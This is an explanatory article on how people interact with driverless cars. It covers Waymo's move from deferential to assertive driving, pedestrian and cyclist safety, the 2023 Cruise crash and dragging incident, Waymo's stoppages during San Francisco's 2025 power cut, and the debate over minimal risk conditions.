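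Real AVs are not flawless. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, among crashes that people would typically report to the police. Streetsblog NYC (2026) complains that in San Francisco the cars often pull into bike lanes to pick up and drop off passengers. A cyclist who regularly has to swerve around them may learn to be wary of AVs.

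Other simulations also rely on untested assumptions about how cyclists behave. *Safety of cyclists interacting with autonomous vehicles* (2024) simulated cautious, normal and aggressive cyclists sharing the road with AVs, and called for research to check these riding styles against real cycling behaviour.

### Looking for carry-over

To show that habits carry over on real streets, a study would have to watch people around automated vehicles and watch the same people later around human drivers. The observers in Greenwich and the cameras in the French and Greek shuttle trials recorded people only around the automated vehicles.

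City-wide crash figures are too crude to show whether cyclists carry habits learned around AVs over to human drivers. Streetsblog NYC argues that the figures show no benefit from driverless taxis so far. Carry-over could be hiding a benefit, but the figures would look the same if the taxis were still too small a share of traffic to affect them. A better test would compare how often human drivers hit cyclists in districts with many AVs and districts with few, before and after the AVs arrived.

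The closest laboratory evidence comes from a virtual-reality experiment with 30 adults aged 21 to 39 and 30 aged 68 to 81. They crossed a two-way street where AVs always stopped and ordinary cars never did. When an AV gave way in the near lane while an ordinary car approached in the far lane, people were more willing to cross and accepted shorter gaps. This arrangement led to the most collisions, and older people took the risk much more often than younger ones.

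The AVs were easy to recognise, so markings alone did not prevent these collisions. But the result is not clear proof of carry-over, because some people may have watched the stopped AV and neglected the other lane, as they might when a courteous human driver waves them across. Real drivers in the far lane would also usually brake.

Drivers in another experiment showed no carry-over. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, had 63 people drive in a simulator while the share of automated trucks varied from 20 to 80 percent. The drivers left longer gaps behind trucks than behind other vehicles, but the gap behind each type of vehicle did not change as automated trucks became more common. The average gap would still lengthen, because drivers spent 48 percent of their following time behind a truck when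 automated trucks were most common, compared with 8 percent when they were rarest. The evidence bears only indirectly on cyclists, because following a truck on a motorway is a different task from deciding whether a car will stop at a junction.

### AVs that slow the traffic around them

Carry-over could also make streets safer if human drivers pick up an AV's good habits. Even if they learn nothing, an AV that keeps to the speed limit slows the cars behind it. In 2015 a police officer in Mountain View, California, noticed traffic backing up behind a Google car doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone. The officer stopped the car to talk to its operators but did not issue a ticket, because the speed was lawful (Fortune, 2015).

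Marcel Moran, a planning researcher in San José, sees such cars as a chance to change drivers' habits. In Streetsblog SF's *Waymo May Finally Teach Americans the Speed Limit* (2025), Moran argues that American drivers rarely expect a ticket unless they are more than 10 miles an hour over the limit, so they have come to treat that margin as normal. Moran finds that having a Waymo nearby makes walking and cycling less stressful. The article is an opinion piece, and Moran does not measure whether other drivers slow down.

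Better compliance could save many lives. Campolettano, Kusano and Victor (2025), in *Potential Safety Benefits Associated with Speed Limit Compliance*, used the sensors on Waymo's cars to measure other vehicles on surface streets in Phoenix and San Francisco. Between 33 and 49 percent of human drivers were speeding, depending on the road. The researchers, all Waymo employees, estimated that if everyone drove at the speeds of Waymo's fleet, 82 fewer people a year would die on these streets, a reduction of 30 percent. Their estimate builds on a formula fitted to earlier crash data:

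relative rate of fatal crashes = e^(0.08 × change in average speed in km/h)

A fall of 5 kilometres an hour in average speed gives e^(−0.4), or 0.67, which means a third fewer fatal crashes.

The figure of 82 lives is an estimate of what full compliance would save. It does not measure the effect of AVs' example on other drivers. Campolettano and colleagues deliberately excluded that effect by measuring only cars travelling in the opposite direction, because a Waymo might influence the speed of those going its own way.

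Their formula can still suggest the size of the effect. If one driver in ten were stuck behind an AV and drove 5 kilometres an hour slower, average speed would fall by half a kilometre an hour and fatal crashes by about 4 percent. Campolettano and colleagues also cite Swedish research on vehicles that limit their speed automatically. It estimated that the speed exceeded by the fastest 15 percent of traffic would fall if 10 percent of vehicles had this feature, but that bringing it close to the speed limit would take more than 70 percent.

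A driver held up behind an AV has not necessarily learned anything and may speed up again when the AV turns onto another road. On a road with several lanes, the driver may overtake it. To tell whether drivers have learned anything or are only being held up, researchers would have to measure how the same drivers behave with no AV in front of them.

Some evidence suggests that AVs smooth the traffic behind them. Smithsonian Magazine reported on two days of tests in Arizona suggesting that a single driverless car holding a steady speed could reduce the stop-and-go waves that form among human drivers. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reviews studies in which drivers behind AVs varied their speed less and had longer times to collision, despite following more closely. *Beyond behavioural change* warns that the closer following may have causes other than a change in how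 people drive.

De Zwart, Kamphuis and Cleij (2022), in *Social contagion when driving among automated vehicles*, tested whether drivers copy the AVs around them. Participants drove in a simulator among traffic that was 0, 50 or 100 percent automated. As the share of AVs rose, the drivers followed more closely but kept a steadier speed. When they waited at a red light beside AVs, they set off sooner and accelerated harder. Only 17 of the 32 participants finished, because the simulator made the others sick.

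De Zwart and colleagues had programmed these AVs to drive assertively, staying half a second behind the vehicle ahead. At 50 kilometres an hour, that gap is about 7 metres. The simulated human drivers took 0.8 seconds to react, during which a car at that speed travels 11 metres, so a driver who fully copied the AVs could not stop in time if the car ahead stopped instantly. Drivers might also copy a cautious AV, but the experiment did not include one.

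## Waymo's move from deference to assertive driving

For years Waymo's cars drove more politely than almost anyone else in San Francisco. At a stop sign, a Waymo would wait for a car that had arrived at the same moment, and it would make room for a driver trying to get round an obstacle. In 2025, after people had had years to get used to this behaviour, the company made its cars more assertive. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) described the change in the Wall Street Journal. Most of the evidence on how people responded comes from news reports, company statements and one reporter's informal test, which describe particular encounters but not how often they happened.

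### What deference cost

Jennifer Jeffries, who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, told Bindley she once sat in one for several minutes behind a double-parked car while someone unloaded furniture. She would not take one downtown until the cars changed. Such stops also delay the traffic behind. In a lane carrying 400 vehicles an hour, a three-minute stop holds up about 20 of them.

Some people held the cars up on purpose, exploiting their caution for amusement rather than to save time. The Washington Post's *Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted* (2024) describes a test ride through Golden Gate Park in which a handful of laughing cyclists weaved in and out of the lane in front of the reporter's Waymo.

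Blocking is more serious when the passenger is the target. In autumn 2024 a man stood in front of a Waymo at a red light on Mission Street, then came back with a second man, and the two demanded the phone number of the woman inside. She repeatedly asked them to move. The public broadcaster KQED reported that the standoff lasted a few minutes and that, after the men had gone, the car stayed still until she pressed the support button.

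A crowd did the same to an empty car in San Francisco's Marina District about a year later. Wang (2025) reported in *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California* that several men climbed onto a Waymo and one jumped off it to cheers. At one point three Waymos had stalled. Police arrived just before 2 a.m. and moved people aside so the car could leave. Waymo said the car had no visible damage.

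A human driver in any of these places might have sounded the horn, edged forward or backed away, and people would have been less sure what would happen next. But only some harassment of riders depends on the car's caution. Of the four riders the Post interviewed, only the woman on Mission Street had harassers who stopped the car by standing in front of it. Another rider's car had halted behind two drivers who were fighting in an intersection. A third was waiting at a red light when a man tried to get in and briefly showed what looked like a knife, and a carload of young men followed the fourth towards her home. The problem in the last two cases was that there was no driver to choose another route or speed away.

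Waymo called such incidents "extremely rare" but gave no count. It was providing about 100,000 rides a week in October 2024, so a rate of one in 100,000 rides would have meant one incident a week. The same rate would mean four a week at the 400,000 weekly rides Peña reported in 2026.

More assertive driving can do little about this. Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving cars, told the Post that passengers cannot order the car to break the rules of the road, for instance by driving at an attacker. Someone standing against the bumper can therefore be confident that the car will stay put, however assertively it drives elsewhere. The Marina crowd gathered some months after Waymo began driving more assertively. In July 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reported another case of vandals leaving a passenger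 helpless.

### "Confidently assertive"

The first public account of the change came in June 2025. William Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor who has studied Waymo's cars since their early days, took a San Francisco Chronicle reporter on a ride. Their car stopped for a pedestrian at a crosswalk, then crept forward before the person reached the far pavement, according to Highways News' *Driverless taxis "beginning to react like humans" in San Francisco*. Riggs saw "a lot more anticipation and assertiveness from the vehicles".

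David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, said the company had expected a trade-off between obeying every traffic law and getting passengers to their destinations in reasonable time. He said it had found none, because an assertive driver is more predictable and does what other people on the road expect. Waymo said the new habits had made its cars safer, but *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) noted that its publisher, SFist, had not seen the data supporting this claim.

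Six months later another product director, Chris Ludwick, told Bindley that Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He called this "really necessary" for operating at scale in a city as busy as San Francisco, and said that cars that are too passive become disruptive. For example, a driver stuck behind a stopped delivery truck faces conflicting rules against crossing a double yellow line and against obstructing traffic. Human drivers go round the truck, and Ludwick said that Waymo's cars now do too.

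Riders and bystanders noticed Waymos driving more assertively. Jeffries began taking them downtown and found that they passed closer to other cars than a human driver would. A startup founder followed two Waymos that changed lanes at the same moment in a two-lane tunnel. At a four-way stop with several lanes, a Waymo moved off with the car beside it instead of waiting its turn. Marc Schreiber was in a crosswalk and had just passed the front of a stopped Waymo when it began to accelerate. He guessed correctly that Waymo had made the programming more aggressive, and he preferred the old version.

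Pulling away early can be safer for an autonomous car than for a human driver because the car can react faster. Suppose a car is waiting three metres short of a pedestrian's path and pulls away at a gentle 1.5 m/s² as soon as the pedestrian has passed its front. If the pedestrian turns back one second later, the car has travelled 0.75 metres and is moving at about 5 kilometres an hour. A car that brakes hard after another 0.3 seconds stops about 1.5 metres from where it started, half the distance to the pedestrian's path. A human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react, and keeps accelerating in the meantime, reaches that path before braking. The pedestrian sees the car start to move but cannot see how quickly it would react.

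A similar calculation supports Ludwick's point about scale. A pedestrian takes about five seconds to cross a two-lane street and is in the car's lane for half that time. If someone steps out every seven seconds, a car that waits for the whole crosswalk to empty has two seconds to get through, while a car that waits only for its own lane has four and a half. Pulling away gently and clearing the crosswalk takes nearly four seconds, so the first car stays stopped for as long as people keep coming, while the second gets through without making anyone wait. This gives Waymo some of the bargaining power that theorists thought a car would need, without physically harming pedestrians if the software works.

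Some of the new behaviour cannot be defended this way. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo that had made a U-turn in front of a sign forbidding it. One resident repeated a friend's account of a Waymo slowing at an intersection without fully stopping, although Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully. Ludwick would not discuss particular cases of rule-breaking. These incidents may have been errors rather than a deliberate change of style.

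### Three stops in ten

Waymo's cars did not always give way to pedestrians even before 2025. In late 2024 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, repeatedly tried to cross a street near his home at a marked crosswalk. He took one step off the kerb and stopped to see whether an approaching Waymo would give way. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* quotes his finding that a Waymo stopped about three times in ten over more than 20 attempts. Darting into the street reliably made the cars stop, but trying in heavy or light traffic, with a companion, or with only one foot out did not.

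Waymo replied that its software looks for "signals of pedestrian intent", including forward motion, and considers the speed and closeness of other vehicles. A car might not stop if the cars beside it were not yielding. This can be safer, because a pedestrian who crosses in front of one stopped car can walk into the path of another. The company did not admit to breaking any law but saw an "opportunity for continued improvement" in how its cars interact with pedestrians.

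California's Vehicle Code requires drivers to yield to a pedestrian crossing in a marked crosswalk. Fowler read this as a duty to stop for anyone in the crosswalk, and Koopman agreed that the cars should have stopped. Waymo's approach makes more sense if someone who has taken one step and stopped is not yet crossing, but a careful pedestrian stops there because the car has not slowed. The code also forbids pedestrians to leave the kerb suddenly when a car is close enough to be an immediate hazard. Darting out is therefore riskier than waiting, both legally and physically, but it was what made the cars stop.

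Fowler was waiting for the car to slow before he walked, and the software was waiting for him to walk before it slowed the car. When neither acts first, the car keeps going because it is already moving. At a rate of three stops in ten, a cautious pedestrian lets two or three Waymos go by, on average, before one stops. A bold pedestrian crosses at once and so has reason to do the same next time.

Stepping out boldly is safe only when the vehicle has enough room to stop. Someone who has learned to do it in front of Waymos may do the same in front of a human driver, who needs about twice as much room. People who cannot dart into the road, such as wheelchair users and many older people, get none of the benefit of crossing this way and wait longest.

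Yoo and Slavkovik meant uncertainty about whether a car will stop to deter only people who cross illegally. Fowler found the reverse when Waymo's cars passed a pedestrian waiting in a marked crosswalk but stopped for one who darted out.

The test was informal and used a single crosswalk. If six of 20 attempts succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 54 percent. Fowler knew that many human drivers don't stop either, but he gave no comparable count for them, so Waymo's cars may have been better or worse than the traffic around them. Some of his friends found the cars too careful on quiet streets, while others found them too aggressive around schools. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024), a summary in the planning magazine Planetizen, adds that Fowler recorded more than a dozen failures to stop in one week. Nobody seems to have repeated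 the test since Waymo changed its driving style, though doing so would be an easy way to measure the change.

### The disputes of 2026

Complaints in 2026 described cars that were too assertive and cars that were too timid, sometimes in the same city. A CNN investigation gathered hundreds of alleged incidents from government records, lawsuits, complaints and videos. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, lists among them failures to yield to pedestrians and close calls with schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users. Waymo responded that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. Both accounts can be true, because a collection of complaints does not include a count of uneventful encounters.

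In late August a two-year-old fell in a crosswalk in San Francisco's Noe Valley, which led to a dispute over the kind of early start that Riggs had seen. Her father, Ben Fisher, said that a Waymo had begun to move from a stop sign just as she stumbled. He rushed forward with the stroller to put himself between her and the car, which stopped about 13 feet (4 metres) away. Waymo replied that the car had stopped before he did so and that its sensors had detected both father and daughter. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler* (Maxwell, 2026) gives both accounts.

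If the car was moving at 10 kilometres an hour and its software worked, it needed about 1.4 metres to stop, so the child was probably safe on either account. But the father could not have known this. He said the car displayed a signal that it was yielding to pedestrians, yet he gave more weight to its movement and did not wait to see whether it would yield.

Meanwhile, the cars still got stuck. In May, Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) reported readers' accounts of Waymos freezing or overreacting to minor obstacles. In November, a driver filmed 23 Waymos lined up behind a van on Brannan Street. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) suggests that a double solid line kept them from passing it. Ludwick had said the cars could now handle this situation. Perhaps the software judged this street differently, for example because of oncoming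 traffic, but the video shows that the old caution has not gone away. Because the cars run the same software, when one waits, the next probably waits too, and the delay spreads from one passenger to the rest of the street.

In August, an unoccupied Waymo stopped suddenly in the middle of a Denver street, and three human-driven cars crashed behind it. Police found the Waymo not at fault and cited one of the drivers for following too closely. Assertive driving was supposed to make the cars easier to predict, but sudden stops like this one make them harder to predict.

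### When every car edges forward

In October 2026 pedestrians in Austin, Texas, filmed robotaxis from three companies blocking one another on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, identifies them as a Waymo, an Amazon Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技 reports in *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026) that, according to the person filming, the Waymo kept inching forward and would not give way, while the Cybercab reversed to make room, went forward and reversed again without breaking the deadlock. The outlet attributes the deadlock to the lack of any means for different companies' cars to negotiate priority.

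Inching forward works with people because they understand it as a claim to the space and usually yield. It works with another autonomous vehicle only if that vehicle's software also interprets the movement as a claim and its next move leaves usable space. The Cybercab did offer room, but that did not resolve the standoff. The video can't show what any of the three programs was computing, so it is weak evidence that assertiveness caused the standoff.

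A second jam followed within about a week. Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, reported that a Waymo had turned right into the wrong lane and trapped a Cybercab between itself and another Waymo. The misjudged turn caused this jam, regardless of how assertive the cars were. Still, events in Austin show a limit to tuning each fleet separately. If every company makes its cars slightly more assertive than its competitors' cars, none gains an advantage and all the cars may spend longer stuck facing each other. A shared rule, such as having the car nearer to a gap reverse into it, would help more.

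### The highway patrol's traffic break

California's restriction on Waymo's freeway driving is less closely connected to driving style. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) imposed it on 11 November 2026, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports two incidents behind the decision. In the first, on 5 November according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. The DMV objected that such incursions kept happening. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and that the cars hit nothing. The cars misread a closed road, and a more cautious car could have made the same mistake.

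The other incident does concern manners. It happened during a traffic break, in which the highway patrol slows a whole freeway by weaving a patrol car slowly across the lanes with its lights on, giving crews ahead time to clear debris or a crash. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, describes a Waymo on Interstate 280 following the patrol cars closely and trying to manoeuvre around them. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, a column for the motoring site InsideEVs, recalls being confused by a first traffic break but staying behind the patrol car. Hogan argues that driving is a social activity as much as a set of rules, and that this was always going to be the hard part for robotaxis.

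Passing a stopped delivery truck and passing a slow patrol car are similar manoeuvres, so a car that is freer to pass obstacles needs to be better at recognising why the vehicle ahead is in the way. This is only a possible explanation for the attempt on Interstate 280, because no published evidence connects it with the new driving style. Waymo paused freeway rides in all its markets and on 20 November recalled its robotaxis for a software update covering closed freeway lanes and intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the pause was the company's second halt to freeway rides in the state that year.

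### Clear signal or shifted risk

Waymo's best argument is that people judge what a car will do by how it moves, so a car that hesitates when it has priority confuses them. The driver behind may not expect it to stop, and a pedestrian may not know whether the pause is an invitation to cross. Going promptly avoids this confusion. A car that drives assertively in this sense can still be very cautious in an emergency. Margines gave the example of a Waymo that had the right of way when another car swerved into its path. The Waymo braked in time to avoid a crash and sounded its horn.

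Passive cars also cause problems for their passengers, the traffic behind them and anyone delayed by a blocked street. If a city loses patience with them, it also loses whatever safety they bring, and Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Riggs has come to think that people hold the technology to an impossible standard while tolerating deaths caused by human drivers, according to California Sun's *Professor William Riggs on why we fear Waymos more than bad drivers* (2026).

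The argument on behalf of pedestrians is that the passenger and the company gain a few seconds at a crosswalk, while the pedestrian, who never agreed to the exchange, gets a smaller safety margin and a fright. Fowler wrote that the episode had taught his family that the safest place around an AV "is inside it, not walking around it". Koopman proposes that the cars stop conspicuously for anyone standing in a crosswalk, which might encourage human drivers to do the same. Waymo instead takes into account whether adjacent cars are yielding, so its cars follow the habits of the drivers around them.

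The claim about clarity also supports only some of Waymo's assertive driving. A car that goes decisively on its turn is easy to read, but one that creeps towards a person still in the road is not. Yang and colleagues thought the same kind of edging forward had made their simulated car hard to interpret. Schreiber was startled, and Fisher thought his daughter was about to die. The two sides are partly arguing about different manoeuvres. Passing a parked van with no one near it does pedestrians no harm, so Waymo could keep doing that and still wait for people to finish crossing. It would then give up some speed at busy crosswalks, where Ludwick says the cars most need it.

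Crash figures alone cannot show how much risk the early starts add, because they leave out near misses. Arizona legislators proposed in 2026 that AV companies be required to report near misses to regulators, but the bill failed to advance. California adopted rules that let police issue citations to AV operators, which they could not do when the San Bruno officers pulled over an empty car for its U-turn.

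## Emergency responses: the Cruise crash of 2023 and the Waymo stoppages of 2025

The makers of an AV have to decide in advance what it will do when something goes wrong. Usually it stops, or pulls over and then stops, to reach a minimal risk condition. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors (GM), pulled over with an injured woman underneath it. In December 2025 Waymo cars stood still in junctions and traffic lanes in San Francisco during a power cut.

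### The crash at Fifth and Market

Most of the evidence about the Cruise crash comes from the company. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with an attached technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and GM. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieces together a timeline from the two documents and recommends assuming that they show Cruise in the best possible light.

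At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody on board and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The times below are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk, in the Cruise car's lane | 9 km/h |
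| −7.7 | The software predicts that she will cross the lane, and the car keeps accelerating | |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 22 km/h |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, with oncoming traffic blocking her way | 24 km/h |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h without braking | 28 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead of it | 30 km/h |
| −0.25 | The software sends commands to brake and steer | 31 km/h |
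| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 30 km/h |
| 0.23 | Its front left wheel runs over her | |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over, dragging her | up to 12 km/h |
| 5.8 | The software registers a wheel fault and begins to stop the car | |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good | 0 |

Nothing about the 2023 Cruise crash suggests that the pedestrian was exploiting the driverless car's caution. She crossed in front of both the Cruise car and a Nissan driven by a person, and the video shows her apparently signalling to the oncoming traffic. The Nissan's driver fled.

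### Relying on a predicted path

The Cruise car accelerated towards a person in its lane because a machine-learning model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Its speed more than doubled in the 2.6 seconds she took to cross. She did clear the lane, as predicted, but the car left no margin in case she came back. Almost five seconds before the impact, the software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but the software checked only whether either path would conflict with the car's own.

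Koopman notes that California's Vehicle Code requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to reduce speed. Going by Exponent's speed figures, a car that had held 22 kilometres an hour after she left its lane would have been about eight metres further back at the moment of the crash, a delay of only one second. With the same late braking, it would have stopped about six metres short of her.

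The Cruise car braked late because its software had lost track of the pedestrian. After the Nissan hit her, the software classified her only intermittently, and it eventually braked for an unidentified object in the road. Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided her if it had braked the instant she landed. The brake command came half a second later, and the car had slowed by less than one kilometre an hour when it hit her.

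Exponent also concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own timings. The car was then about 23 metres from where it would hit her, and hard braking at that speed stops a car in about seven metres. Exponent's conclusion that a human driver would probably have hit her too is better supported. Exponent allows two to three seconds for a driver to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and just over a second to brake, which is more than the 2.9 seconds available. But some drivers would have slowed earlier on seeing someone stranded in the next lane.

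### Pulling over after a collision

Cruise also assumed that its cars were usually safer out of traffic after a crash. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed with NHTSA, says that the cars were designed to limit danger and "other disruption" after a collision, in many cases by pulling over. Pulling over makes sense after a minor bump, because a car left in a traffic lane blocks the road and may be hit from behind.

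Cruise had also come under public pressure to keep its cars out of the way. In August 2023 a long line of them had stopped in San Francisco's North Beach, and the city had complained repeatedly about cars that obstructed traffic and fire crews. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have encouraged Cruise to have its cars move off at once after a collision, as the car in the 2023 crash did.

The car's response depended on where its software located the impact. It was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, and to pull over into the outermost lane after a less serious side collision. The woman was lying too low for the laser scanners to detect her, except for one raised leg that pointed towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side collision. Because Cruise's map had the edge of the outermost lane wrong, the car began to pull over a twentieth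 of a second after stopping, even though it was already in that lane.

The car dragged the woman about six metres. Her feet and lower legs were visible to one of its cameras throughout. Remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already moving by then. It stopped only because she was holding it back, which made one wheel turn out of step with the others, and the software treated the mismatch as a mechanical fault. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 30 metres. Exponent judged this part of the crash much more harshly than the first impact, concluding that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

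### Another person's mistake

Quinn Emanuel wrote that the accident would not have happened without the Nissan's driver. Koopman calls this "narrowly true" but no excuse. Other people will keep causing emergencies around AVs, so an AV has to respond reasonably whoever is to blame. He adds that the pedestrian could have been in danger even if the Nissan had not hit her, because she might have seen it coming and run back towards the pavement, across the Cruise car's path.

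Cruise employees thought it unrealistic to expect a car to keep track of someone in such a collision, and used the phrase "insane hypothetical". They had a point, because no designer can list every way a person might end up under a car, but Koopman's remedy does not require such a list. He proposes that after a collision a car should not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone who might be underneath, and that it should wait briefly for a remote assistant. This covers accidents that nobody has imagined, though the car blocks a lane for a minute or so.

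Koopman's argument is strongest for the dragging, which the car alone caused. For the first impact, it depends on the standard the car is held to. He complains that Exponent keeps changing that standard, sometimes crediting the car with more than human foresight and sometimes excusing it because a human could not have reacted in time. The first impact can be excused if AVs need only match a competent driver, but that excuse is weaker for a company that promotes its cars' all-round sensors and quick reactions.

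### The end of Cruise's robotaxis

A bystander called the emergency services two minutes after the crash, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors ever did. Responders arrived six minutes later. They used the car's communication link to ask the staff in Arizona to keep the car still while they freed the woman.

On 24 October the state suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gave two grounds: the cars were not safe for public operation, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Officials said the company had not told them about the dragging when they met the day after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees already knew about it. Cruise's staff had tried to play the full video to regulators over poor internet connections but had not described the dragging aloud.

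Cruise stopped all its driverless cars two days later and recalled the software on 950 of them. Cruise said that with the new version, the car would have stayed where it was. Its chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24 percent of its workforce.

Cruise's penalties came to about $2.1 million. NHTSA imposed $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. The company also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The state's utilities commission added $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. All three penalties were for what the company left out of its account, not for the pull-over manoeuvre itself, so they give other companies a strong reason to be candid but little guidance on what a car should do after a crash.

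GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition (GM, 2024). The regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation a month later. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) lists five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, three of which caused injuries, among 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians.

### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Fortune (2025) reported that it affected 130,000 customers at its height. Waymo's cars stopped mid-ride, and videos showed several standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

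The cars were supposed to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that they sometimes also asked a remote worker to confirm the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited where they were.

Waits become long when requests arrive even slightly faster than staff can answer them. Suppose staff can answer ten requests a minute. If nine arrive each minute, cars rarely wait long. If 12 arrive, the queue grows by two every minute, so after an hour 120 cars are waiting and a car that sends a new request waits 12 minutes for an answer. Waymo said the procedure had worked in smaller power cuts.

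Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, first considered other explanations, including a failure of the mobile network or cars that rejected advice. He also suspected that companies manage queues of requests badly, which could make delays spiral beyond what a shortage of staff would cause. Waymo's account fits this last explanation best. Some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so answering requests in the order they arrived could clear a car to move while another still blocked its way. Smith thinks this is hard to solve if the system treats each car as independent.

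Drivers stuck behind a Waymo could wait or steer round it into a junction with no working signals. Pedestrians walking between the halted cars could not tell which would move next, because a car waiting for a remote worker's answer looks the same as one that has broken down. eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* reported that police and fire crews directed traffic by hand at the main junctions. The city advised people to stay at home. The dark signals would have caused jams even without robotaxis, and Waymo names them as the main cause, but it accepts that its cars' delays added to the congestion.

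Waymo eventually suspended the service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began updating the software with information about power cuts so that the cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency plans and its training for emergency crews.

The update is a further step in Waymo's move towards assertive driving and involves the same kind of trade-off. Relying less on the confirmation checks, which Waymo had introduced as a precaution, means fewer stranded cars but also fewer chances for a person to catch a mistake. Waymo did not say how often a remote worker had overruled a car, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection the checks gave.

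### How risky a minimal risk condition may be

The term "minimal risk condition" comes from SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the remaining risk need not be the smallest possible, or even small.

Smith has argued for four years that the definition of a minimal risk condition should set a threshold that a stopped car must meet. In the standard, a level 3 system drives itself but relies on a person to take over when prompted, while a level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition without that help. Under a loose definition, a car that halts in a busy lane and waits for a remote worker can pass as level 4. Smith argues that if it pauses there in a way that a human driver would not, it is arguably level 3. The label matters because a company that runs cars with empty driver's seats is claiming that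 they never need a driver to take over.

A crude minimum standard, such as a ban on stopping in traffic lanes, would be dangerous. Cruise's car had stopped in a lane, and it injured the woman further when it moved off to find a better place. Smith's standard avoids this problem by comparing the car with a human driver. A person who had just hit something would stay put, and a person at a dark traffic light would wait for a turn and go, so both the Cruise manoeuvre and the Waymo stoppages fail his standard.

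That comparison is harder to turn into software. Cruise's car pulled over because it had recorded the wrong kind of collision, and it would have complied with any rule written for the kind it recorded. Koopman's proposal to wait after every collision is safer when the car's information is wrong, but it needs someone to answer promptly, which Waymo's staff could not do on the day of the power cut. A company that relies on remote help in emergencies would need enough staff for the worst day, or cars that can manage safely if no answer comes.

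### Work for police and fire crews

Emergency crews have had to adapt to AVs more than most people. When a car has no driver to shout or wave at, the crew may have to speak through the car to someone in another state, as responders did at the Cruise crash. By the time of the power cut, Waymo had trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars.

Dealing with robotaxis is now partly routine for emergency services. A CNN investigation, summarised by Maxwell, found that San Francisco police often have to help stalled robotaxis. Waymo staff also ask for welfare checks on passengers who do not get out, and crews have sometimes found them drunk and asleep. Waymo says it has more than halved its emergency calls about passengers. In Austin, city leaders said Waymos had obstructed the response to a mass shooting in March 2026.

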